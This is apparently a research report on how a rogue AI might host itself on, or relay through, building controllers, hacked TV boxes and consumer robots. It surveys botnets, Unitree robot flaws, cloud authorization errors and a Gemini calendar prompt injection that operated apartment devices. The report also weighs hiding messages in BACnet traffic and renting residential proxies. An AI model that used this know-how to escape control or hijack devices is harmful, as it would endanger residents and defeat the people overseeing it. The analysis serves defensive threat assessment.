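The 2021 attacks on KNX systems did more lasting damage. KNX is a building automation standard widely used in Europe, and its devices have an optional password to prevent unauthorised changes. In a German office building, intruders erased the settings of three-quarters of the automation devices and locked them with their own password. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that staff had to switch the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers for several weeks. The manufacturers could not unlock the devices.

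The security firm Limes Security finally recovered the password from the memory of one device. The attackers had used the same password throughout the building, so the engineers could restore the system within half an hour. If the attackers had set a different password on each device, recovery would have been much harder. They left no ransom note, and the system kept no logs, so their identity and purpose remained unknown.

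Other buildings had similar trouble. In one, the owners believed the intruders had used an internet gateway that builders had installed temporarily and forgotten to remove. Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022) reports that researchers knew of at least 20 affected buildings by November 2022. CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) classifies the flaw as an overly restrictive lockout and reports that attackers were actively exploiting it. The main fix is for installers to set the password themselves and give it to the building's owner. KNX also has a secure version for computer networks, but Umbelino says installers frequently ignore it.

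Attackers still use lockouts of this kind. Censys reports that in July 2026, CISA warned of intruders changing the passwords on exposed controllers at American water facilities. Some communities had to boil their water, and operators ran equipment by hand for long periods. The weakness was much the same as in building systems.

### Which parts could an intruder use?

Classic BACnet's lack of authentication mainly lets intruders control equipment. An ordinary command can start a fan or change a temperature, but it does not install a program. To use a device as a host or relay, an intruder also needs a login with enough authority or a flaw that lets outsiders run their own software, such as those in Aspect, SmartServer and Niagara.

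| Part of the BMS | Host | Relay | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | plausible with 16 GB of memory or more | good | most systems in the building |
| Supervisory controller | a very small model at best | good | the equipment it coordinates |
| Gateway between protocols | unlikely | good | potentially everything connected to it |
| Field controller | no | poor | the equipment wired to it |
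| Light switch or blind controller | no | no | its own light or blind |

The server is the part most useful to an agent in every column. An agent could attack it with the methods that work on other company computers, without needing a flaw in the building software. An owner can remove much of this advantage by keeping the server updated and separate from the office network.

Gateways and supervisory controllers would probably be better at relaying a rogue AI's messages than at running the AI itself. They are on all day and often connect networks that are otherwise separate. An intruder may also be able to hide its messages in normal traffic. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* describes an earlier simulation of a college campus in which researchers sent extra data alongside valid BACnet messages.

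An agent can use a field controller without taking it over. If the controller accepts classic BACnet commands, the agent only needs control of another device that can reach it, such as the server, a gateway or an infected laptop.

Too little building equipment is exposed to the internet for a rogue AI to run on it at large scale. Even if all 134,000 hosts in the Censys count belonged to buildings, there would be less than a tenth as many as there were devices in the Kimwolf botnet at its peak. Most would probably be controllers or gateways with too little memory to run a useful model.

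## How secure are home hubs, TV boxes and appliances?

Home devices vary widely in how secure they are. A hub from an established company usually checks its own software when it starts and installs updates automatically. Many cheap TV boxes do neither, and some are sold with malware already installed. Criminals have taken over millions of these boxes and kept some of the resulting botnets running for years. A rogue AI could therefore probably find plenty of home devices to relay its traffic, but far fewer that could host a model.

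### Common weaknesses

A default password is a factory-set login, often the same on every unit of a product. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, mainly by trying a short list of these passwords. Peterson (2026), who led the US investigation of Mirai, writes in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* that the code appeared on a hacking forum in 2016 and that the botnet's three administrators were convicted in 2017. Other people kept using the code, and Kimwolf, the TV-box botnet mentioned earlier, descends from it.

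Debugging access is a more recent problem. Developers use it to install and test software on Android devices, and manufacturers should turn it off before sale. Some TV boxes leave the factory with it on, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Anyone who can reach such a box over the network can install a program without logging in. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, a January 2026 report by Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, found that 67% of the Android devices in one large proxy network allowed this.

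That is much like the open port in Zhou and Freeman's simulated network, which would be unrealistic for a well-run company server but is fairly realistic for this kind of TV box. The share among all TV boxes is presumably lower than 67%, because the devices in Synthient's sample were already relaying strangers' traffic, often through software that came with the box. A home router also normally stops outsiders from reaching the box directly, so an intruder needs a way past the router.

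Some products are infected before or during set-up, so a strong password doesn't prevent it. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) says that some devices already have malware on them when the customer buys them, while others require apps during set-up that contain a backdoor, or hidden way in.

Other devices become insecure because their makers stop sending updates. An oven can easily outlast its manufacturer's software support. A cheap TV box may already be out of date when it's sold, and the owner can't always tell. CUJO AI's *Android Set-top Box Lies about Its OS Version, Comes Pre-infected with Malware* describes one that reported a false version of Android.

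Cloud accounts are a separate risk because many home devices receive commands from the manufacturer's servers. A stolen customer password usually gives an intruder access to devices in only one home, but control of the servers, or of a staff account with authority over them, could give access to the product in every home that uses it, even if the devices themselves have no flaws.

Criminal botnets can also be taken over through their control panels. Krebs on Security's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026) reports that the operators of the Kimwolf botnet shared a screenshot indicating that they had broken into the control panel of a rival, BADBOX 2.0. An AI that did something similar would gain many devices at once, without having to break into each one.

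### Better and worse products

When a well-designed hub starts, code in its chip checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the operating system. If somebody has altered the system, the check fails, and the hub refuses to run it or restores a clean copy. An intruder can still exploit a flaw while the hub is running, but a restart often removes whatever they added, and an automatic update can then fix the flaw.

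Even good hubs have flaws. At Pwn2Own Ireland, a hacking contest in October 2025, researchers took over both the Home Assistant Green and the Philips Hue bridge, in some cases by combining several flaws. Such a flaw can affect every hub that runs the same software. The organisers report the flaws to the manufacturers and normally withhold the details for 90 days to give them time to send out fixes. With an unbranded TV box, there may be nobody to report a flaw to.

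A signature only shows who approved the software, so it offers little protection if the manufacturer is dishonest or careless with its signing keys. Spur, a company that identifies proxy networks, ran a supervised test in which an AI model gained control of a suspicious TV box within hours (Spur, 2026). The model was helped by weak signing and by engineers who handled the box for it.

Google's certification of Android devices is a useful but imperfect guide for buyers. The Vo1d malware infected 1.6 million TV devices, according to *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet*, a report by XLab, a laboratory at the Chinese security company QiAnXin. Google said that Vo1d ran only on boxes with a modified open-source version of Android, not on certified Android TV products (heise online, *New version of Vo1d botnet on hundreds of thousands of devices*). But in 2026 Google found that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong,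 had got around its security tests by loading malware just after the customer first switched the box on. Google says it has since fixed this weakness (Krebs 2026, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*).

Price is a poor guide to a device's security. *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (Krebs, 2025) describes a streaming box that large American retailers sold for about $400. Security experts warned that the box required software that relayed other people's internet traffic through the buyer's home network.

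### BADBOX 2.0 and later cases

Most of the TV-box botnets make money as residential proxies, which pass a customer's internet traffic through somebody's home connection so the traffic seems to come from there. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that criminals use these services to hide who and where they are.

BADBOX 2.0 is the largest documented example. The FBI found it on TV streaming devices, digital projectors, car entertainment systems and digital picture frames, most of them made in China. Its operators sold or gave away access to the homes, and other criminals used it. The security company HUMAN had counted about 74,000 infected devices in the original BADBOX of 2023. Zorz (2026) reports in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* that the second version had spread to more than 10 million devices in 222 countries and territories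 by 2025.

Efforts to stop BADBOX have had limited success. BADBOX 2.0 came to light after the first version was disrupted in 2024. Qurium (2026), a non-profit that investigates online attacks, judges that legal and technical attempts to shut down the network's infrastructure failed. In November 2026, HUMAN announced that it had disrupted BADBOX 3.0, which reuses parts of both earlier versions. The infected boxes play advertisements in a hidden window and serve eleven proxy networks. HUMAN links the operation to a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Nobody has published a reliable count of the infected boxes.

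In the Videostrong case, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the manufacturer deliberately built and ran a backdoor in more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. The company sold access to criminals, who added their own malware. Krebs reports that the backdoor was also in karaoke machines, digital signs and devices for remote healthcare.

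Google and its partners took down the network in late October 2026. They also disrupted the servers of Videostrong's customers, who had infected devices in other ways, and they expect this to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices.

### Kimwolf

Kimwolf shows how quickly someone can take over devices that are already on sale and in use. Its operators found that some residential proxy services let customers reach other devices in the home where the proxy runs. They used this to get past the router and take over TV boxes that had debugging access open.

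Synthient dates Kimwolf's activity from early August 2025 and estimated about five months later that the botnet had more than two million devices. Its operators used Aisuru, an older botnet, to give it a start, according to Krebs on Security (2026). It therefore probably grew more slowly than if it had started from a single device, which would have required doubling about once a week on average. Ordinary malware directed by people was able to reach two million poorly secured devices, and an AI worm could target the same population.

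Estimates of Kimwolf's size differ. XLab counted 1.8 million devices (SecurityWeek, *‘Kimwolf’ Android Botnet Ensnares 1.8 Million Devices*), while the US charging announcement, reprinted by Alaska Native News, gives only "over a million". Much larger numbers may come from counting internet addresses, which change often in many homes. Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week, six times the number of devices it estimated.

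The operators rented out the boxes as proxies and sold attacks that flood a target with traffic. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) attributes more than 25,000 attack commands to Kimwolf, but XLab found that Kimwolf was mainly used for proxying. By October 2025, Aisuru's operators had also moved towards renting out devices, which is quieter than launching attacks and, according to Krebs on Security (2025), more lucrative and sustainable.

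Defenders repeatedly disrupted the Kimwolf botnet. On 28 December 2025, the proxy service Kimwolf relied on most closed the route it used to enter home networks. Dozens of other proxy services made similar fixes, and these changes helped break the botnet into smaller pieces. In March 2026, the Justice Department seized servers and domains belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices.

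Kimwolf's developers had already prepared for such action. After two takedowns in December, they gave the infected boxes several backup ways to receive orders, which Unit 42 found when it examined a new version in February. By May, experts had told Peterson that Kimwolf was running again. Its attacks measured less than 10 terabits per second, down from about 30 at its peak, so the disruption had probably removed much of its capacity. US prosecutors have charged a Canadian man with running Kimwolf. He had denied involvement in an earlier interview.

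| Botnet | Published size | Main devices | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | over 10 million | TV boxes, projectors, picture frames | parts reused in BADBOX 3.0 |
| Kimwolf | about 2 million | TV boxes | running again by May 2026, with weaker attacks |
| XCPE | over 1.3 million | TV boxes | taken down in October 2026 |
| BADBOX 3.0 | no reliable total | TV boxes | disrupted in November 2026 |

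### How long do the devices stay infected?

In 2018, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Internet of Things Devices as Proxies for Anonymity* advised owners to restart their devices regularly, because most malware at the time was stored in memory and disappeared on restart. Restarting doesn't remove malware in a TV box's factory software, because the malware runs again when the box starts. Synthient recommends wiping or destroying infected TV boxes.

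Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Popa, another botnet of TV boxes, relayed traffic through millions of them for four years before researchers linked it to a commercial proxy company in June 2026. A typical infection will have been shorter, since some owners will have thrown their boxes away and others bought new ones. Still, the earlier example, in which an AI outbreak loses 10% of its devices each day, may greatly overstate the losses among boxes like these.

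Owners would be more likely to notice a model than a relay. Relaying traffic uses little of a box's processor, whereas a model would keep it busy for hours and could make films stutter. Even flooding attacks strained the devices infected by Kimwolf until they stopped responding, Peterson explains. In a January 2026 message, an account that Peterson attributes to the alleged operator complained that the proxies worked badly whenever somebody launched an attack.

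### How many could host an AI?

Papernot told Vennavally-Rao that smart home gadgets are poorly secured because people once considered them low-value targets. He expects AI to make them more valuable targets, since it could use them to reach more sensitive devices or use their computing power. The botnets are good evidence for the first use but much weaker evidence for the second.

Two million devices can produce an attack of 30 terabits per second if each sends 15 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. Neither an attack like this nor proxying needs powerful devices or much memory. According to the Justice Department, most of the devices in the four botnets it disrupted were things like video recorders, webcams and routers. Nearly all of these are probably not powerful enough to run a useful model.

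Kimwolf's TV boxes are better candidates, but many cheap boxes have only 1 or 2 GB of memory, while those in Zhou and Freeman's experiment had 4 GB. If a quarter of two million boxes have 4 GB and half of those are online at any time, 250,000 are available, or about 16,700 groups of 15. Together they would generate about 6,500 tokens per second, roughly as many as 23 A100s at the speed estimated earlier. Even if all two million boxes were suitable, they would match fewer than 200 A100s.

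The quarter and the half are guesses, but a record-size botnet would give a rogue AI only modest computing power. Agents spread across thousands of homes would, however, be harder to shut down than 23 chips.

The AI would also have to share infected TV boxes with other malware. CyberSec24's *GreedyRat Botnet Hijacks Android TV Boxes for Bandwidth* (2026) reports that researchers found six to eight bandwidth-selling programs on a typical box infected by the GreedyRat botnet. Each program uses some of the memory a model would need. Newer botnets also compete for the same vulnerable devices, so adding their published sizes together would count many boxes more than once.

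These devices are so plentiful as relays that an agent with money and a server could rent access to them instead of capturing any itself. Synthient found Kimwolf's operators offering unlimited traffic through their proxies for about $1,400 a month, close to the upper estimate for renting an A100 full-time.

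## How secure are consumer robots?

Researchers have taken full control of several walking robots over Bluetooth, and mistakes in manufacturers' cloud services have exposed thousands of robot vacuums at once. In one test, a hijacked humanoid attacked another in the same room, but there seem to be no reports of robots infecting each other in ordinary use. The robots best able to host an AI are rare, and most vacuums, though common, lack the computing power to run a useful model.

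### What makes a robot different from a TV box

Unlike a hijacked TV box, a hijacked robot can move around a building. Robots often have cameras and microphones, and some are heavy enough to hurt people. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) calculates that a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules of energy, about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres.

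Legged robots also have to keep their balance. A vacuum that loses contact with its controller can stop, but a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a remotely operated four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs and fall. An intruder who can only disrupt the robot's messages might still damage it or injure someone nearby.

An intruder can get into a robot through its wireless connections or through the manufacturer's cloud service. A Bluetooth flaw mainly endangers robots near the attacker, while a cloud flaw can expose every robot that uses the service.

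### The 2025 Unitree flaws

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a way to take over the four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and the humanoid G1 and H1, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access, which allows them to do anything on the robot's computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were already testing a Go2.

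The weakness was in the feature that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. Unitree had protected this feature with encryption keys, but every robot had the same ones, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them on any other. The robots also didn't properly check the Wi-Fi details they received and could treat part of them as a command, a mistake known as command injection. All four models had the flaw because their firmware shares the same original code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

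Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. BeyondMachines reports that the company told them fixes would take quarters or years and later stopped replying. Nine days after Makris and Finisterre went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

It's still hard to tell which firmware versions are safe. *CVE-2025-35027*, from Spain's national cybersecurity agency INCIBE, lists Unitree's G1 and H1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 and its Go2 and B2 firmware up to 1.1.8 as vulnerable. Unitree may have fixed the later versions, or perhaps nobody had tested them when the agency made the list. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519* gives no fixed version.

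*The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes how Benn Jordan demonstrated what looks like the same kind of flaw in a Unitree robot dog eight months after UniPwn. Jordan's robot may not have had the latest update, but in October 2026 OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a critical command injection flaw in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, which are newer than the versions on INCIBE's list. Even if Unitree has fixed the original flaw, it has evidently made the same type of mistake elsewhere.

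### The 2026 G1 flaws

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access to a Unitree robot, this time the G1 EDU. The EDU is the version of the G1 with a separate AI module, which makes it one of the more plausible hosts for a rogue AI. But Laflamme gained access to the computer that controls the robot's movement, so an intruder would probably need another step to run a model on the AI module.

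One method requires access to the robot's network and exploits weak checks on files sent to its chatbot. The other starts over Bluetooth and needs a key specific to the robot. That should have been much safer than the shared keys UniPwn exploited, but Unitree's cloud service gave the key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. Laflamme then used a memory error in the Wi-Fi set-up software to take control.

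Unitree handled these reports much better than those of the previous year. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company added the missing ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward, and that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. The cloud fix stopped the exact Bluetooth method he had demonstrated, and owners didn't have to install anything.

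The errors in the robot itself took longer to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Version 1.5.5.0, which Unitree released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked this himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the same two flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

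### Can one robot infect another?

Makris and Finisterre said that a robot infected through UniPwn could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them automatically. This was an inference, but a reasonable one, since a hijacked robot has a Bluetooth radio and a computer that will run the attacker's code. Their published example only makes a robot restart. In October 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) still listed exploitation of the flaw as a proof of concept.

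Laflamme tested the idea with two G1 robots in one room. The test is evidence that one robot can infect another. A worm would also need the second robot to infect a third, and so on, which a test with two robots can't show. The method also relied on the cloud error that Unitree has since fixed.

None of these accounts describes this kind of spread outside a laboratory. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quotes an earlier review that found no major, publicly documented cyberattacks on humanoids. The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for office computers, because an infected robot might go unnoticed.

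Distance would limit a Bluetooth worm even if every robot were vulnerable. In a warehouse with 20 G1s, the worm might infect all of them quickly, but it couldn't spread further until somebody took a robot to another site or one walked there. A worm that reached a household with one robot would usually stop spreading there, and most owners have too few robots to keep an outbreak growing.

Cloud flaws don't have this limit. At a Chaos Computer Club event in December 2025, another team reported that a flaw in the cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. A rogue AI that found such a flaw wouldn't need a worm. But the manufacturer can close a cloud flaw for every robot at once, while a worm that used only Bluetooth could keep spreading until owners updated their robots.

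### What data does the G1 send to its manufacturer?

Alias Robotics, a robot security company, audited the G1 in 2025. For 10 minutes on 9 September, its researchers recorded what the robot sent to outside servers (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*). Every five minutes it sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes containing the battery's condition, the temperature and force at each joint, the robot's orientation, the state of its software services and how busy its computer was. This happened without the user being told or asked for consent, which the researchers argue breaks European privacy law.

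The audit found that the robot collected sound, video and maps of its surroundings and had software capable of streaming them, but it did not confirm that the robot sent them. The abstract of Mayoral-Vilches's longer report nevertheless lists audio and visual data among the information transmitted. The shorter paper is probably more reliable on this point, because it separates what the researchers captured from what the robot could do.

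However, the paper's own figures leave room for doubt. It gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the connection that carried the reports, which over five minutes would be about 39 megabytes, more than 8,000 times the size of one report. The paper does not explain the difference. The rate may have been a brief peak, or the robot may have been sending something else. A longer recording of the decrypted traffic could settle the question.

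Alias Robotics informed Unitree before publishing. In a statement on 29 September, Unitree acknowledged "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues". These may include the data reports, but the passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes doesn't mention data collection. *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that the United States had banned sales of Chinese humanoids over concerns that included hijacking, stolen data and tampered updates.

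In the same audit, the researchers installed an AI hacking agent on the G1's main computer, which has 8 GB of memory, and directed it at Unitree's cloud service. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared several possible attacks. The service rejected its attempt to connect without a login, and the researchers chose not to go further. They don't say which language model the agent used or where the model ran, so the test isn't evidence that the G1 can host one. It shows that a robot can make a good relay, since the agent benefited from the connections Unitree's servers already accepted.

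### Robot vacuums

The clearest case of home robots being hacked outside a laboratory came in May 2024, when strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse at their owners through the speakers. Australia's ABC News reported the attacks that October. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other websites.

A much larger exposure came to light by accident in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Azdoufal could watch live video, turn on microphones and create floor plans of strangers' homes.

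The flaw was in the server, not the vacuums. As DroneXL (2026) explains, Azdoufal had a genuine login for his own device, but the server didn't limit which devices that login could reach. He reported the problem, and DJI fixed it. A hobbyist with an AI assistant found the flaw without looking for it, so an AI agent looking for flaws might well have found it too.

A researcher known as tokay0 found a similar mistake in Shark vacuums. Someone with the digital certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to others in the same region of the cloud service. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the first one's certificate to control the second. On models with the necessary hardware, this also gave access to the camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

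In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one cloud region. About 674,000 returned a reply associated with the command feature, so a very large number of vacuums may have been at risk, but he didn't try to control them. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026. There is no public evidence that criminals exploited the flaw.

An AI with access like Azdoufal's could use a vacuum to look around a home or drive it into somebody's path, but it would need another flaw to run its own software on the vacuum.

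### How far do the findings apply to other robots?

Researchers study Unitree's robots partly because they are affordable and easy to buy, Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. The long list of Unitree flaws therefore doesn't show that its robots are less secure than others, or that expensive robots have the same flaws. Boston Dynamics gives each of its four-legged Spot robots its own encryption keys, according to Sabouri, so extracting one robot's keys wouldn't give access to the others. Sabouri found only a few studies that directly tested the security of four-legged robots.

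Alias Robotics called the G1's security the most mature it had seen in a commercial robot, which would imply that most others are worse. But the company's comparison table lists the G1 as having no secret keys built into its software, even though the same paper reports keys that every unit shares. This contradiction makes the comparison too unreliable to support much of a conclusion about the industry.

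Mistakes in cloud services are more likely to be a common problem. DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree each had a server that checked whether a user or device was genuine but not whether it was authorized to access that particular robot. Three manufacturers are a small sample, but they make very different products and are unlikely to have copied the mistake from one another.

| Flaw | Location of the mistake | Robots within reach | State of the fix |
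|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn (2025) | robot | four Unitree models in Bluetooth range | announced, but the safe versions are unclear |
| G1 EDU Bluetooth flaw (2026) | robot and cloud service | those in Bluetooth range | cloud part fixed, firmware fix released but not confirmed |
| DJI Romo (2026) | cloud service | nearly 7,000 worldwide | fixed |
| Shark vacuums (2026) | cloud service | others in the same cloud region | fixed |

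A new database from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, covers more manufacturers. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that of the database's 255 records of robot-specific flaws, 167 (65.5%) describe ones an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. About half of the 255 have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. Because these percentages count known flaws, not robots, an owner can't use them to judge how likely a particular robot is to be insecure. But the low share of confirmed fixes suggests that slow or undocumented repairs are common across the industry.

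The number of robots in use matters as much as their security. The market research firm IDC counted about 20.6 million robot vacuums shipped worldwide in 2024. Unitree, one of the largest makers of humanoids, said it shipped more than 5,500 of them in 2025. Four-legged robots are cheaper and have been on sale for longer, but there are probably only tens of thousands of them. Even if a rogue AI captured every humanoid Unitree shipped in 2025, it would have less than 0.3% as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet. Many of those robots would also be the basic version, which has no AI module.

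## Could an AI agent operate a building, home or robot, and with what effect?

In many homes, an AI agent could operate the heating, lights or blinds without hacking them, because the owner has already connected an AI assistant to them. Commercial buildings are starting to get similar connections. AI models can also program and steer some robots, though they react far too slowly to keep a robot balanced themselves. Most of what an agent could do with this access would be a nuisance. The dangerous cases mainly involve buildings that people depend on, such as hospitals, and robots heavy enough to injure someone.

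### AI assistants in homes

According to Google, its Gemini app can control lights, power outlets, thermostats, heaters, blinds, televisions, washing machines and vacuums once a user connects it to a home. The permission covers every home and device that the user's account can reach, including any added or shared later. An owner who connects the app to control a few lamps may therefore also give it control of a heater added a year later.

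Gemini can't unlock a door, complete a security action that needs a PIN, or add devices to the home. Google describes the controls as "for convenience only" and tells users not to rely on them where a failure to start or stop could hurt someone. But Gemini can switch on a smart plug regardless of what is plugged into it.

Assistants are also accepting less precise instructions. In May 2026, Google began letting owners describe an event in ordinary words, such as a delivery or a raccoon near the bins, and have a camera trigger other devices when it sees that event (Google, 2026). A stranger outside can therefore trigger devices inside, but only those the owner has linked to the event. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* explains that Alexa+ treats the remark "It's dark in this room" as a request to adjust the lights. T3's *Alexa+ just got a major free update* reports that Alexa+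 now works with more brands, including the vacuum maker Ecovacs, and can choose which device to use without being told.

Locks usually have more protection. The lock maker Schlage says most smart home systems require a PIN to unlock a door by voice.

Software for enthusiasts can give an AI much wider powers. Home Assistant, which runs on the Green hub described earlier, connects to ChatGPT, Claude and other AI apps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use other programs. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page lists two built-in sets of tools. One controls only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The other requires an administrator account, and can read all the home's logs and history and perform any action. New connections offer both sets by default, with the read-only option turned off.

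This weakens a sensible precaution in Home Assistant. The software's own voice assistant can't control a device until the owner opts in for that device, according to *Best practices with Assist*. This is meant to prevent a voice command from operating a lock or garage door by accident. An AI app with the administrator tools isn't limited to the devices the owner has chosen, although Claude asks the user before it uses a tool unless the user has chosen to always allow it. A similar platform, openHAB, leaves full access off by default, so the wider setting isn't technically necessary.

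### AI assistants in commercial buildings

In August 2026, the building equipment company Johnson Controls (2026) announced AI agents for its OpenBlue platform that recommend actions and automate routine work. It also announced a function that reduces the energy used to circulate air by nearly 10%. DBTA's *Johnson Controls Debuts AI Powered OpenBlue Platform* says this function adjusts air handling continuously, while the platform's assistant "executes approved workflows".

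A program that tunes air handling usually adjusts a few settings within limits that engineers have chosen, so a sentence in an email can't give it a new goal. An assistant built on a language model is more flexible and therefore easier to mislead, and its safety depends heavily on who approves its workflows and how carefully.

Siemens also separates its assistants from its building controls. Memoori's *Siemens AI Strategy in Smart Buildings* lists four assistants that answer questions, guide users, write documentation and create charts, while another product controls the heating and ventilation. Somebody who misled one of these assistants would probably get a wrong chart without affecting the heating.

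Niagara, the platform on the JACE 9000 supervisory controller, is becoming more open to AI models. *Niagara 5, Cloud Evolution, and the Shift Toward Intelligent Buildings* (2026) reports that Tridium, which makes Niagara, has introduced MCP and a service that sends a building's alarms, history and full data model to the cloud. Slides in Tridium's *Using Niagara to Advance AI* advertise live reading and writing, so connected software can change settings as well as view them. Niagara has more than a million installations, according to Memoori's *AI Strategies of the Smart Building Incumbents*, though presumably few have an AI agent connected so far.

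The data model, which records what each item is and how it relates to the others, could be as useful to a rogue AI as the write access. Building equipment often has cryptic labels, so an intruder who finds a value to change may not know which fan it belongs to. The model largely removes that difficulty.

### The Gemini calendar study

Prompt injection is the placing of text where an AI assistant will read it and treat it as an instruction. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used it to operate devices in a real apartment. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and an ordinary remark later in the conversation triggered the action. In the Tel Aviv apartment, the lights went out, the shutters rolled up and the boiler came on (Wired, *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned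 Calendar Invite*, 2025).

Gemini's design included a safeguard against this. A central model coordinates several specialised agents, which can't start one another, so the calendar agent could not directly activate the home agent. But the central model reads whatever the calendar agent returns, so the planted instructions still reached it, and it could not reliably distinguish information from commands.

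The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, three of which involved home devices. The others included deleting appointments, stealing emails and starting a video call. The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, but their list puts 10 of the 14 (71%) in that range. They delivered the video-call attack in two ways, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, or 73%.

In these ratings, a threat's impact is the worst of its scores for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Opening the windows was rated critical because someone could photograph the residents, while the risk of burglary scored one step lower. Attacks on the boiler and lights had only a moderate impact, but their overall risk was high because they were so easy to carry out. No home scenario received the top safety score, which is for life-threatening outcomes such as the hijacking of a moving car.

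The researchers rated almost all the attacks "very likely", based on how easy they are to carry out rather than how often they happen. An attacker needed a laptop, moderate skill and the victim's email address. Andy Wen, who manages security for Google Workspace, told Wired that real-world prompt injections were "exceedingly rare".

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions. It says all users had these protections before the researchers published their findings.

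Nassi and colleagues estimate that the defences they recommend would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower, though they calculated this without retesting Gemini. With the defences in place, their six measures of how easy an attack is would average 1.17, just under the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six would leave the windows at high risk. Google says in a later post that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

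Wen also objected that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar. They replied that some of the 14 attacks also worked through an email subject or a document title. This only partly answers his objection, because all three home scenarios in the paper used calendar invitations. However, according to the paper, a sender the victim already knows, such as a colleague, may get past stricter settings.

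### Would a rogue AI need to trick an assistant?

In the Gemini study, the assistant carried out instructions that people had written, so the study is not evidence that an assistant would open the windows on its own initiative.

A rogue AI on a distant server could also send an invitation, and language models are very good at writing convincing English. If the injection worked, the agent could use the home's devices without getting past the router or installing anything. It could do only what the assistant has permission to do, so a lock that requires a PIN should stay closed.

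An assistant that went rogue itself would already have those permissions, and so would one that made a mistake, as Saxton's small model did with the garage light. The boiler comes on in all three cases, and a rule limiting what the assistant can switch on would help in each.

### Project Fetch

Operating an unfamiliar robot takes more skill than turning on a boiler, which takes one short command. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much an AI model helps people operate such a robot. In August 2025, the company randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own software, and finally without human steering.

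The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information online and gave up on the easiest connection method until the organisers gave them a hint. Once connected, the other team wrote their steering program faster than the Claude team did.

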